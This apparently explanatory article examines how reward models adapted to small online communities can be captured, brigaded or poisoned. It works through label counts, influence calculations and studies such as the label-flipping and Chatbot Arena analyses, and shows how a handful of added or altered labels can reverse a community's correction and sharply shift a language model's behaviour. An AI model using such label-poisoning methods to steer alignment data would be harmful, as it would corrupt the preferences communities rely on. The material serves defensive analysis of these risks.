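# Capture and Poisoning of Small Community Preference Samples

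## How a preference model is adapted to a community from a small sample

A preference model, called a reward model in most technical papers, is a statistical model that predicts which of two responses people will prefer. Developers of AI language models fit it to a large collection of human judgments and use its scores to steer what the language model writes. The judgments come from a broad population, so the scores follow that population's average taste. A particular community, such as a patients' forum or a political discussion group, may have quite different expectations.

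Developers can adapt a general preference model to a community by fitting a correction to it from a community sample, meaning a few dozen or a few hundred local judgments and the people who gave them. This is cheap, and it gives some say to groups far too small to train a model of their own. It also concentrates influence, because a few hundred answers decide how the model behaves towards thousands of members. An organised faction, a crowd of outsiders or one person running invented accounts may therefore be able to control how the model behaves.

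### From judgments to scores

A preference model is adapted to a community using preference labels, each of which records a judgment that one response is better than another. Suppose a member of an online health forum asks whether a sore knee is a reason to stop running, and a language model drafts two answers. One opens with sympathy and suggests seeing a doctor. The other tells the member to stop for two weeks and restart at half the distance. A reader who picks the second answer has produced one preference label. A vote can also be a preference label if developers treat it as this kind of judgment.

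To turn labels into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response y to a question x has a score r(x,y), and the chance that a reader prefers y to a rival y′ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y) − r(x,y′)]))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. A neural network computes each score from the text, so judgments about sore knees also affect the scores of answers to questions that nobody has judged.

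Developers fit the base preference model on a large population before they use any local data. It treats the population as a single average person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) that if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a model that always gives the first leaves 49% of them unhappy every time. A community's preferences can differ from the average consistently in one direction. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) studied five Reddit forums on recovery from opioid use, where members frown on prescriptive advice. About 35% of the answers the researchers generated with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, broke that norm. Members of another health forum might instead want blunter answers than the general public does.

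### The local correction

For such a forum, developers can keep the base model as it is and add something to its scores:

r(x,y) = r0(x,y) + d·f(x,y)

Here r0 is the base score. The features f(x,y) are a fixed list of numbers that describe the response, such as how blunt, long, or technical it is. The local correction is d·f(x,y), where d holds one weight per feature. Only d depends on the community's labels.

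Developers fit d by penalised logistic regression. For each label, write Δr0 for the base score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and Δf for the same difference in features. The fit picks the d that minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−[Δr0 + d·Δf])) + (λ/2)‖d‖²

The sum runs over all local labels and is small when the adapted scores put the chosen responses well ahead. The last term is the penalty, which grows with the size of the weights, so it pulls d towards zero and the adapted model towards the base model. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and λ sets its strength.

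In a simple example, a forum supplies 40 labels on pairs that each contain a blunt answer and a gentle one, and the only feature is bluntness (1 for blunt, 0 for gentle). The base model scores the gentle answer one point higher, so it predicts that readers will choose the blunt one 27% of the time. Forum members chose it 28 times out of 40, or 70%. With no penalty, the fit gives bluntness a weight of about 1.85 and the adapted model predicts 70%, matching the sample. With λ = 5, the weight is 1.2 and the prediction is 55%, roughly two thirds of the way from the base model to the sample. The same penalty has less effect when there are more labels, and with 400 in the same proportions the prediction rises to 68%.

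Other recent papers use similar corrections for other purposes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a learned term to an existing reward function and penalises that term towards zero wherever the function already agrees with the human judgment. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a frozen reward model with an added correction, built from learned weights on features of the model's internal activity. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a paper on image generation, makes the clearest case for shrinkage. When each user supplies only a few pairs, a shared component pools the evidence from all users, and the penalty limits personal deviations that the data do not support. However, the penalty does not depend on who gave a label, so it reduces the influence of a sincere minority as much as that of a dishonest one. Even with the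 penalty, each label in a small sample can have a considerable effect.

### Two designs for fitting from few labels

Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind learn reward features from many people's labels, each tagged with an anonymous rater number. A neural network turns each response into a short list of numbers, the features, and each rater has a list of weights of the same length. A response's score for a given rater is the weighted sum of its features. Training adjusts the network and the weights together, so the features come to describe how raters differ. For a new person, developers freeze the network and fit only that person's weights, using logistic regression on the person's own labels. This last step is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. The new weights replace the base score instead of adding to it, but the difference is slight, because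 expressing them as the population's average weights plus a deviation gives the same formula as the local correction.

The test used UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 61,000 training pairs, and simulated users. Each user liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its share of adverbs, and chose accordingly. A model that treats everyone alike predicted 62.6% of choices for 500 users who were not in the training data. Reward features did worse with five labels per user (58.9%), but reached 70.5% with ten, 76.6% with thirty and 79.0% with ninety, so most of the gain came by the thirtieth label. This is a favourable case, because simulated users never contradict themselves and real people do. Barreto and colleagues also used published reward models in place of groups of real people. With fifty labels, their method matched or beat the shared model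 in most of those comparisons.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) freezes an existing reward model and uses its internal representation of each response, a list of 4,096 numbers. A learned matrix compresses that list into a handful of basis scores that all users share. (The name stands for low-rank reward modelling, and "low rank" is the mathematical term for describing many tastes as mixtures of a few.) Each user has non-negative weights on the basis scores, and the weights sum to one. For a new user, *LoRe* keeps the basis fixed and fits only the weights.

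The reported gains for new users were large. On PersonalLLM, a dataset with simulated users, nine labels per user raised accuracy from the 86.4% of a single shared model to 93.3% when tastes were very diverse. On Reddit TLDR, where workers compared summaries of posts, fifty labels per user raised accuracy from 60.0% to 66.2%. Fifty is still a usual number on that dataset, and *One Adapts to Any* (2026) also uses fifty for each new user. On PRISM, which records the feedback of 1,500 participants in 75 countries, about four labels per user seemed enough to raise accuracy from 61.0% to 71.0%.

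Those figures are no longer reliable. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that the released code wrote the preferred response as plain text and the rejected one as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks. The model could therefore tell the two apart by their punctuation. After they fixed the formatting, accuracy in their runs fell from about 98% to about 59%, level with the unadapted base model. The LoRe team confirmed in correspondence that the fault had affected the published numbers.

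Eldagla and colleagues also tested on real data whether fitting a model to each new user helps. Their method splits each user's weights into a population term and a personal deviation, with a shrinkage penalty on both. They fitted the population term on 140 participants in Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries, and froze it. Then they fitted a deviation for each of 60 new users on 5, 10, 25 or 50 labels. The personal fit did not beat the population term alone at any sample size, and with five labels it was 1.2 percentage points worse. The population term beat the base model by 2.9 points on people whose data was not used to fit it.

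This result concerns individuals. A community pools many people's labels, which is closer to the population term that worked. But the participants behind that term typically gave a couple of hundred labels each, far more in total than a small forum could collect, and the gain was about three points. The signal from honest labels in a small sample may therefore be quite weak.

A sample can still be easy to steer when people's real preferences leave only a faint signal in it. Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial, consistent preference in PRISM's data without changing the number of labels per person, and accuracy rose from about 54% to about 83%. They did this by altering the numerical representations of the responses, to test whether their method could find a preference that was certainly there. The experiment therefore does not measure an attack, but it suggests that a consistent pattern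 is easy to learn even from a sample that reveals no usable differences between people.

### Where the labels come from

Commissioned annotators are the most controlled source, because developers choose and pay the people who compare responses and know who answered and how often. But the right people can be hard to find. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) wanted members of particular subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) to judge their finished model and could not recruit enough of them. They settled for paid workers who resembled the members. Among these workers, 58% used the relevant subreddit at least occasionally and 13% used it daily.

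An open call avoids the need to recruit raters. A forum pins a poll or a comparison page, and anyone can answer. The organisers reach real members this way but give up control over the mix, because the respondents are those who noticed the call and felt strongly enough to answer. This loss of control is also serious in theory. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's error on its sample can differ from its error on the whole population. With a fixed set of raters, part of that bound remains no matter how many labels each rater gives. For a fixed total of labels, the bound is smallest when each label comes from a newly drawn person. By that measure, two hundred labels from ten enthusiasts are a poorer basis than two hundred labels from two hundred members. The proof also assumes that raters are selected at random, which an open call does not ensure.

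Records of ordinary activity are the most plentiful source. Mittal and colleagues, for example, inferred some of the norms of their recovery forums by comparing the highest- and lowest-scored replies to the same post. ComPO, the 2024 method of Kumar and colleagues, was an early attempt to do this at scale with a mechanical rule. When two comments reply directly to the same question and the later one has more upvotes, the later one counts as preferred. Earlier comments have been visible for longer and so have had more time to collect votes, which makes a later comment that overtakes them better evidence of approval. Kumar and colleagues kept a pair only if the preferred comment had at least twice the other's votes, and kept at most five pairs per thread.

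The rule yielded about 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits. Giving a reward model each pair's subreddit improved its predictions only a little, from 66.1% to 66.2% in the science forums and from 63.3% to 64.5% in those on gender and sexuality. The language models trained on these pairs did somewhat better with human judges, who preferred the community-aware version in 46.5% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 37.1%. Reddit publishes vote totals but not who voted, so each label combines the votes of an unknown set of people. The rule as described also sets a ratio but no minimum count, so four votes against two would produce a label in a quiet thread.

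In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (March 2026) use no human preference labels. They assume that the replies a community accepts resemble one another. A sentence encoder converts every past context and reply into coordinates, with similar texts close together. For a new question, the method finds the 150 most similar past contexts and retrieves the replies members gave there. The preferred answer of two candidates is the one that lies where those replies are more densely clustered. The method then trains a language model on these pairs, just as it would on human judgments.

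Gerard and Volkova tested the idea on seven subreddits where votes had already established a preferred answer. In their summary, they report that density picked that answer in 58–72% of pairs, although their figure for one cooking forum is 57%. Guessing would give 50%, and a reward model trained on human preference data reached 65–80% on the same forums. Accuracy was higher where voters agreed more strongly. The past replies used in this test included both popular and unpopular ones, so density reflected what members commonly write as well as what they approve of. Gerard and Volkova then applied the method to eating disorder support groups and Russian-language conflict forums, which had no labels. In 54–58% of comparisons, AI judges preferred the resulting model to one fine-tuned on the same community's text. The researchers advise against the method where communities are small, polarised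 or changing fast, and they warn that coordinated engagement can distort it.

### Capture, brigading and poisoning

Each of these sources is open to different attacks. An attacker may control who answers, what they answer, or which items receive labels, and the kinds of interference are named roughly according to which of these the attacker controls.

Capture occurs when a subgroup dominates the community sample out of proportion to its share of the community. Suppose a tenth of the health forum's members want blunt answers, care about this more than anyone else, and supply 36 of the 60 responses to an open call. Every respondent is a member and every label is sincere, but the correction still learns the preference of that tenth because the group controlled who answered.

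Brigading is coordinated voting or labelling by people who arrive together, often from outside the community. It too affects the sample by changing who answers, but it also raises doubt about whether those people have a right to answer. Where labels come from votes, a brigade also influences which items are labelled, because it chooses which threads to visit. Under a rule like ComPO's, a pair of comments enters the data only once the votes are lopsided enough, so a brigade can create a label as well as change which comment it favours.

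Poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of labels to shift the fitted model in a chosen direction. It works mainly by changing the answers. The poisoner may be a legitimate annotator who gives false judgments or an intruder who edits stored records. Some poisoners also control who answers, by inventing respondents whom the system counts as separate members. The categories overlap. Outsiders who vote together are brigading but not poisoning if their votes are sincere, and doing both if they vote against their own opinions.

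Control over items is the least obvious way to influence the fit, because it can work through honest labels. In the fitting formula, a false answer swaps the chosen and rejected responses and so reverses the signs of Δr0 and Δf, while the choice of items determines what Δf contains. Suppose every question put to the health forum is about medication doses, and every pair sets a blunt answer against a gentle one. Members may sincerely want bluntness there. The fit then gives bluntness a large weight, and the adapted model applies that weight to a question from someone recently bereaved.

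## How far a few labels move the local correction

Anyone who wants to steer a local correction has to outweigh the honest labels in the community sample. How many labels this takes depends mainly on how many members answered and how evenly they split. The calculation is simplest for a single question with two possible answers.

### One yes-or-no question

Suppose n members of the health forum each say whether they prefer blunt answers or gentle ones. The honest margin, m, is the gap between the majority and minority shares when only sincere, eligible members answer, so a 55–45 split has a margin of 0.1. The majority then leads by m·n labels. Adding that many labels to the minority side produces a tie, and one more reverses the result. An attacker who can change existing labels needs only about half as many, because switching a label from the majority to the minority reduces the lead by two.

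If 40 members split 22 to 18, an attacker can reverse the majority by adding five labels. If 10,000 members split 5,500 to 4,500, the margin is still 10% of the sample, but the attacker has to add 1,001. When the margin is a fraction m of the original sample, the added labels needed for a tie make up m/(1+m) of the enlarged sample, or about 9% in both cases. A small sample is vulnerable because that share may be only four or five people.

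| Honest labels | Split | Added labels that reverse it | Altered labels that reverse it | People needed to add them, at ten labels each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22–18 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 200 | 110–90 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 550–450 | 101 | 51 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 5,500–4,500 | 1,001 | 501 | 101 |

Chance also matters more in a small sample. If the whole forum divides 55–45 and the organisers pick 40 members at random, the minority view comes out ahead about 21% of the time without any interference. Five extra labels for the minority raise that to about 56%. The organisers cannot tell from the totals alone whether a minority lead is due to chance or to extra labels.

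The last column of the table assumes that one person can supply ten labels, which is common when a forum posts a page of comparisons and lets people work through it. Suppose 30 members judge one pair each and favour bluntness by 18 to 12. One more member, who likes gentle answers, judges ten pairs and picks the gentle answer every time. The labels now favour gentleness by 22 to 18, although the people favour bluntness by 18 to 13. This member may be sincere. The 40 labels also hold less information than labels from 40 different people would, because ten labels that always agree amount to one opinion. The sampling error is about that of a sample of 12 people with one label each, since 40²/(30 + 10²) is 12.3.

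### The influence of one label

A local correction is a fitted model, so a label's effect also depends on what the model already predicts. The best weights d are those at which the labels and the penalty balance:

Σ (1 − pᵢ)Δfᵢ = λd

Here pᵢ is the probability that the adapted model assigns to the choice recorded in label i. The label's residual, 1 − pᵢ, is close to zero when that probability is high and close to one when it is low. Each label pushes the weights in the direction of its feature difference Δfᵢ, in proportion to its residual, and the penalty pushes them back towards zero.

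One more label upsets the balance, and the weights move until it returns. The distance depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the weights leave their best values. To a first approximation,

change in d ≈ H⁻¹Δf(1 − p), where H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ΔfᵢΔfᵢᵀ + λI

The matrix H is the curvature, and I is the identity matrix. The change in d is the influence of the label.

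With bluntness as the only feature, the curvature H is a single number. Suppose the base preference model scores blunt and gentle answers equally and the sample is close to an even split. Each label then adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to H, so 40 labels add 10. A new label has a residual of 0.5 and moves the weight by 0.5/10 = 0.05. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is also the change in the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' chances of being preferred. It changes each answer's chance by a little over one percentage point. A 22–18 split corresponds to log-odds of 0.2, so four labels added to the smaller side cancel it, which matches the simple count. Among 10,000 labels, one added label moves the log-odds by only 0.0002.

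Altering a label removes one push and adds the opposite one, so near an even split it moves the log-odds by about 0.1.

A label that disagrees with the model's prediction has more effect than one that agrees, because its residual is larger. If 36 of 40 labels favour blunt answers, the model predicts bluntness 90% of the time and the curvature falls to 3.6. One more label for bluntness has a residual of 0.1 and moves the log-odds by about 0.03. A label for gentleness has a residual of 0.9 and moves them by about 0.25, although reversing the result would still take 33 such labels. A residual can never exceed one, which limits how far a single surprising label can move the log-odds.

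The feature difference has no such limit. Suppose 40 evenly split labels compare answers that differ by one unit of bluntness, and someone adds a label for a pair that differs by four units. That label moves the weight by about 0.14, almost three times as far as a label for a one-unit pair would. Whoever chooses the items therefore influences how far each label moves the weight, as well as which features it concerns.

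### What shrinkage costs the honest members

The penalty λ adds directly to the curvature. With 40 labels near an even split, a penalty of 10 doubles the curvature from 10 to 20, so an added label moves the log-odds by 0.025 instead of 0.05. The penalty therefore seems to defend against an attacker, since it halves the effect of each label they add.

The penalty also weakens the influence of honest members. Suppose 40 of them favour blunt answers by 30 to 10. Without a penalty, the learned correction is 1.10 in log-odds, and the model predicts bluntness 75% of the time, which matches their split. With a penalty of 10, the correction is 0.51 and the model predicts bluntness 62% of the time. The penalty removes slightly more than half of the correction, and the members would need many more labels to recover it.

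When the base model is neutral, shrinkage also does not change how many added labels it takes to reverse a result. Five added labels turn a 22–18 majority into a 22–23 minority, and the fitted weight changes sign whatever the value of λ. The penalty only makes the correction smaller, both before and after the labels are added.

When the base model favours one answer, shrinkage pulls the adapted model towards that answer. If the base model puts the gentle answer ahead by g points, the penalty has the same effect as 2λg extra labels for gentleness at the point where the adapted model is evenly balanced. In the earlier example of a forum that chose bluntness 28 times out of 40, g was 1 and λ was 5, so the penalty was equivalent to ten labels. An attacker would need 17 added labels to make the model favour gentle answers without the penalty, but only seven with it. A faction that wanted bluntness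 in a forum split 20–20 would have to overcome those ten labels before the model favoured blunt answers. Strong shrinkage is thus a reasonable protection against attackers who want something unusual, but it serves a community poorly when the community's own tastes are unusual.

### Many features and few labels for each

Real corrections have more than one feature. Members may want blunt answers about exercise, gentle ones about a diagnosis, and short ones about almost everything, and each preference needs its own evidence. If 200 labels are spread evenly over 20 independent directions (combinations of features that have to be learned separately), each direction gets about ten labels.

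Each of these preferences therefore has only ten labels in the community sample. The curvature in that direction is 2.5 near an even split, and one added label moves the log-odds by about 0.2. If all 200 labels concerned the same preference, one more would move the log-odds by 0.01. An attacker who spreads ten labels over all the preferences adds half a label to each direction and has very little effect. If all ten concern answers about a particular medicine, they equal the number of honest labels on that subject while making up less than 5% of the enlarged sample. A check on each person's share of the total would probably miss this.

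Leverage is the statistical measure of how exposed a part of the fit is. For a label in the sample,

leverage = p(1 − p)ΔfᵀH⁻¹Δf

Leverage runs from zero to one and measures how much of the evidence about a pair comes from the label on that pair. Without a penalty, the leverages add up to the number of independent directions, so the average is 1/40, or 0.025, in the single-question sample and 20/200, or 0.1, in the larger one. High leverage alone does not mean that a label has distorted the fit, because a label that agrees with the prediction has a small residual and changes little. A label has a large influence when it has both high leverage and a large residual.

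A label with leverage close to one has almost no similar labels in the sample. Suppose exactly one label concerns advice to the recently bereaved. Without a penalty, the fitted weight for that preference can grow without limit, because no other label opposes it. With λ = 1 and a neutral base model, that label shifts the log-odds by 0.4. A correction with many features therefore needs some shrinkage, even if it disadvantages honest members. Even with the penalty, one person can set the direction of advice on any subject that nobody else has judged.

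### When different labels produce the same correction

The fit compresses a list of labels into a few weights, so many different lists must lead to the same weights. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) worked out the implications for an annotator who can change labels but not the questions or answers.

When the features are fixed, the labels affect the fit only through their projection onto the features. This projection is a short list of totals, one per feature. A feature's total is the first response's value minus the second's, summed over the pairs where the label favours the first response. Two sets of labels with the same totals give the same fitted model, with or without a shrinkage penalty, because the labels appear in the balance condition only through those totals.

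With bluntness as the only feature, the correction depends only on how many labels favour the blunt answer. Suppose an attacker alters ten labels, six in favour of bluntness and four against. The net change is two, so altering two labels would have had the same effect. With more features the cancellation is harder to see, but finding the smallest equivalent set of changes is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves reliably.

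Kusaka and colleagues also gave bounds on the cheapest attack. Let δ list the changes that some existing attack makes, with one entry per label, and let Pδ be the projection of that list, which is the part the features can register. The minimum number of altered labels is at least

(sum of the squared entries of Pδ) / (largest absolute entry of Pδ)

The minimum number of label changes needed for the same effect is never more than the number altered in the original attack. If the projected changes, Pδ, leave every label with a valid probability between zero and one, the minimum is also no more than the sum of their absolute values. In Kusaka and colleagues' simulations, the true minimum lay between the lower bound and this sum, which were typically a factor of three or four apart. The theory assumes the attacker can set each label to any probability, but real labels are all-or-nothing, so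 the equivalence is approximate.

The saving depends on having many more labels than features, and in the simulations it appeared once there were about five times as many. Kusaka and colleagues then trained language models of three sizes, with 3,072 to 5,120 features, starting from an attack that altered 5% of the labels to make answers longer. On a dataset of about 161,000 comparisons, their method cut the number of altered labels by 20–30%, although answers also lengthened less than under the original attack. On a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, it cut the number by 8–13%. It made no reduction on the smallest dataset, which had fewer than 4,000 comparisons and fewer training labels than features.

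The theory predicts that last result for a small sample. When there are at least as many independent features as labels, the projection leaves δ unchanged. No other set of labels then produces the same fit, so if the original attack altered k labels, the lower bound is exactly k. Kusaka and colleagues proved that if developers add features to a fixed set, an attacker who wants the same final scores must alter at least as many labels as before. They suggest that this makes models with more features more robust.

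That advice is risky for a small community. The bounds give the number of labels needed to reproduce a complete set of scores across every feature, but few attackers need that much. A faction that cares about one medicine only needs to move one direction, and extra features make this easier by leaving fewer honest labels in each. With 4,000 features and 200 labels, an attacker gets no reduction in the number of labels needed to hit an exact target, but separate preferences may still rest on one or two labels each. A correction with 20 features and 200 labels is well within the range where such reductions appear, but each preference has more honest evidence behind it. The second design is probably safer, provided the 20 features describe what the members disagree about.

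### Searching for the most influential labels

Organisers who have already collected a sample can measure how much their result depends on a few labels. Testing every small subset is impractical. With 400 data points, removing every possible set of four takes more than a billion refits, or over 33 years at one second each. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2021) presents a shortcut, devised for economists, that works for most common statistical models, including logistic regression.

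In their audit, the analyst first fits the model as usual and computes each data point's influence on the conclusion of interest, using the same inverse curvature as above. The analyst then sorts the points by influence and adds up the largest effects in one direction until the predicted change is big enough to overturn the conclusion. Finally, the analyst removes those points and refits the model. The ranking is approximate, but the refit is exact, so a conclusion that changes on refitting depends on the removed points.

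Broderick and colleagues found that some published results depend on very few people. In a trial of expanded access to small loans in Mexico, with about 16,500 households, the estimated effect on household profit was −4.55 dollars a fortnight, which the original study rightly treated as indistinguishable from zero. Removing one household made the estimate positive. Removing 15 changed it to 7.03 dollars, with a standard error of 2.55, which would normally count as statistically significant.

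A large sample did not prevent this, and Broderick and colleagues explain why. A conclusion is fragile when its signal, the distance the estimate must move before the conclusion changes, is small relative to its noise, a measure of how much individual data points vary in their influence. Collecting more data shrinks the standard error but does not change this ratio much, so the share of the data that can overturn the result stays roughly constant. For a yes-or-no question near an even split, with an honest margin of m, the signal is about 2m and the noise is 2, so the ratio is about m. Removing a share m of the labels, all from the majority, produces a tie, which in the 22–18 sample means removing four of the 40 labels.

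### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, applied this audit to Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by Bradley–Terry scores, which come from the same kind of logistic regression as a local correction, except that the features record which two models took part. Removing just two of the 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed the top-ranked model.

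The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, and in both of the removed votes one of them had lost to a much weaker model. The fitted scores made such a loss unlikely, so the residuals were large. Huang and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.1, to compare the answers, and it picked the GPT-4 answer both times. The votes may have been careless or unusual. Nothing suggests an attack, but the audit cannot distinguish a malicious label from a surprising but honest one.

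The ranking was fragile because the two leading models had nearly equal scores. A shortage of data does not explain it, since one of the two had taken part in more comparisons than any other model on the site. When Huang and colleagues deleted every comparison involving the second-placed model, so that the leader's nearest rival was further behind, the number of votes needed to change the top model rose from 2 to 38. It rose to 63 when they also deleted the models in third to fifth place, even though each deletion made the sample smaller.

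Results from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written test conversations, support the same conclusion. It has 3,355 human votes, about a seventeenth as many as the Arena data, but changing its top model took 92 of them, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues suggest that its questions separate strong models from weak ones more clearly, and that its 58 expert judges, mostly graduate students, are more consistent than casual visitors. Both explanations are plausible, although nobody has tested them separately. MT-bench also compares only six models, so there are fewer close rivals. It averages about 670 votes for each score it estimates, compared with about 900 in the Arena data, so the difference isn't due to having more votes per score.

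Clear questions and broad agreement among members make a community's correction more stable, and organisers can improve the questions. But in a sample of 200, even MT-bench's 2.74% threshold amounts to only five or six labels. A wide margin raises the share of labels an attacker needs, and the sample must also be large for that share to represent many people.

Ordinary statistical checks can miss this kind of fragility. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Arena votes at random, far more than two, the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On the eight other datasets, including MT-bench, the top model never changed. Random removal simulates chance variation, not the effect of an attacker or organised faction adding labels that all push the same way.

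*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the comparison to added and altered votes. Altering votes was the most efficient method in all seven datasets. Changing the top model on MT-bench took 46 altered votes or 92 removed ones, which matches the two-to-one ratio of the simple count. On the Arena data it took three altered votes or five removed ones. Huang and colleagues had needed only two removals there, so these numbers are best read as upper limits on the votes needed. Adding votes was harder. It took nine on the Arena data, and on MT-bench even adding votes equal to 5% of the dataset was not enough. Access to stored labels is therefore more dangerous than the ability to submit new ones, because someone who can delete or alter votes can pick out the surprising ones that already support the result,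 whereas an added vote between two well-matched models has a residual of about 0.5.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which a model overtakes its rival only when the confidence intervals around their scores no longer overlap. This took 13 times as many changes on average, but several rankings were still overturned within the 5% budget. Organisers could apply a similar rule and adopt a correction only when the evidence clearly excludes an even split. But honest majorities would fail this test too. A 55–45 preference needs about 380 labels before a 95% interval excludes 50–50, more than many forums will ever collect.

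The audit can also miss several labels that support one another, because none looks influential alone even though removing them together would change the result. Statisticians call this masking, and a group that votes as a bloc would be likely to produce it. The audit can therefore prove that a result is fragile, but finding nothing does not show that the result is safe.

### From a small shift in scores to a large change in behaviour

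So far the effects have been changes in a preference model's scores, and a shift of 0.05 sounds harmless. Developers use the scores to train a language model, however, and this step can magnify small differences. The usual method rewards the language model for high-scoring responses and penalises it for moving away from a reference model, normally the version that existed before this training. The best solution gives each response a probability proportional to

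(its probability under the reference model) × exp(r/τ)

where r is the score and τ sets how strongly the training holds the model to the reference. Kusaka and colleagues used τ = 0.1 in their experiments. At that setting, raising one response's score by 0.05 multiplies its odds against any other response by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. One added label in a sample of 40 is enough to do this.

Suppose the base model and the reference model are both neutral, and the sample is the one that split 22–18 in favour of blunt answers. The honest labels put the blunt answer ahead by 0.2 points, which becomes odds of about 7.4 to 1, so the language model gives blunt answers 88% of the time. After five added labels, the blunt answer trails by 0.04 points and the share falls to 39%. The five labels change the preference model's prediction by six percentage points and the language model's share of blunt answers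 by 49.

These figures describe the theoretical optimum, which real training usually doesn't reach. A larger τ also weakens the effect. At τ = 1, a shift of 0.05 changes the odds by only 5%. But amplification happens even without an attack, since the honest sample turned a 55–45 split among members into a model that sided with the majority nearly nine times out of ten. Shrinkage helps more here than it did with reversals. With a penalty of 10, the honest labels produce blunt answers 73% of the time and the five added labels lower that to 44%, a drop of 29 points instead of 49.

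## How organised groups come to dominate a small sample

Capture can reverse a 22–18 split with five extra labels, all of them honest, if members who prefer gentle answers respond to an open call more readily than the rest of the forum.

### Response rates and the make-up of the sample

The extent of capture depends on how large the group is and how much more often its members answer. Let q be the group's share of the community, a the proportion of its members who answer, and b the proportion of everyone else who answers. The group's share of the sample is then

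qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

Suppose the health forum has 1,000 members, and 100 of them belong to a group that wants blunt answers. If 60% of the group and 5% of the other members answer an open call, the sample contains 60 people from the group and 45 from the rest of the forum. The group, a tenth of the forum, then makes up 57% of the sample. At the same response rates, a group with 5% of the members would make up 39% of the sample.

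For a group of a given size, only the ratio between the two response rates matters. In this example it is 12 to 1.

| Group's share of the community | Share of the sample if it answers at 3 times the others' rate | At 6 times | At 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| 5% | 14% | 24% | 39% |
| 10% | 25% | 40% | 57% |
| 20% | 43% | 60% | 75% |

A group can decide the result without making up half of the sample. Suppose everyone in the 5% group wants blunt answers, while the other members prefer gentle ones by 60 to 40. Then 43% of the forum wants bluntness, but 63% of the sample does. If the other members were split the same way, a group of 17 among the 1,000 members would be enough to give bluntness a narrow majority in the average sample.

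A larger forum doesn't solve the problem. With 100,000 members and the same response rates, there would be 10,500 responses, and 57% would still come from the group. The sampling error would almost vanish, but the survey would still measure the preferences of those who responded rather than those of the whole membership. Raising the other members' response rate from 5% to 20% would help, reducing the group's share to 25%.

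The formula counts people, but organised members may also judge more pairs each. If they judge ten pairs each and everyone else judges three, the group that makes up 57% of respondents supplies 82% of the labels.

### Why organised groups answer more

The best measurements of such gaps come from local politics, because many local elections and meetings attract few people. Many American cities and school districts hold "off-cycle" elections, on a different day from state and national ones. Anzia (2011), in *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups*, cites evidence from California that turnout in city elections is 36 percentage points higher when they coincide with a presidential election. A person who is already at the polling station can vote on local matters with almost no extra effort. When local elections fall on a separate day, most people stay at home, but those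 with a large stake in the result still vote.

Organisation widens the gap because a group can remind its supporters of the date and drive them to the polls, while doing nothing for its opponents. These efforts also have more effect when few people vote. Anzia points out that 500 extra votes are far more likely to change a result when 10,000 people vote than when 40,000 do. Coordination is even easier on a forum, where one message with a link to the poll can reach a whole group.

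In Education Next's *The Union Label on the Ballot Box*, the political scientist Terry Moe compared turnout among school employees and other residents in nine California districts. In Charter Oak's 1997 school board election, 7% of registered voters voted, compared with 46% of the teachers who lived in the district. At those rates, a group that made up a tenth of the electorate would cast about 42% of the votes.

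To test whether teachers vote at higher rates simply because they are more public-spirited than their neighbours, Moe looked at teachers who lived in one district but worked in another, and so had no job at stake where they voted. In Claremont, 23% of these teachers voted, compared with 57% of teachers who both lived and worked there and 18% of all registered voters. The local union had no reason to mobilise people who worked elsewhere, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a personal stake from that of good organisation, but it suggests that the two together matter more than civic spirit.

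Moe estimated that 108 school staff voted in Charter Oak, only about 6% of those who took part. But just 89 votes separated the lowest-placed winner from the highest-placed loser, so a united staff vote could have decided that seat. Moe had no record of how the staff voted.

Anzia examined whether this kind of turnout affects policy by comparing teachers' pay in 672 districts across eight states. Districts with off-cycle elections paid new teachers 1.5% more, teachers with a master's degree and ten years' experience 3.8% more, and those at the top of the pay scale 4.2% more. Strong unions may win both convenient election dates and higher pay, and Anzia acknowledges that her measure of union strength is crude. Texas provides better evidence of cause. A 2006 law there forced about a fifth of school districts to move their elections to the same day as national ones, and those districts then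 gave teachers significantly smaller rises.

In her dissertation, *Election timing and the political influence of the organized*, Anzia argues that organised groups gain most when the benefits they seek are concentrated, the costs are spread widely and few rivals are organised. An open call on a forum can easily meet all three conditions, for example when a few members care a great deal about blunt answers, the rest would barely notice a small change in tone, and nobody campaigns against it.

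### Who speaks at planning meetings

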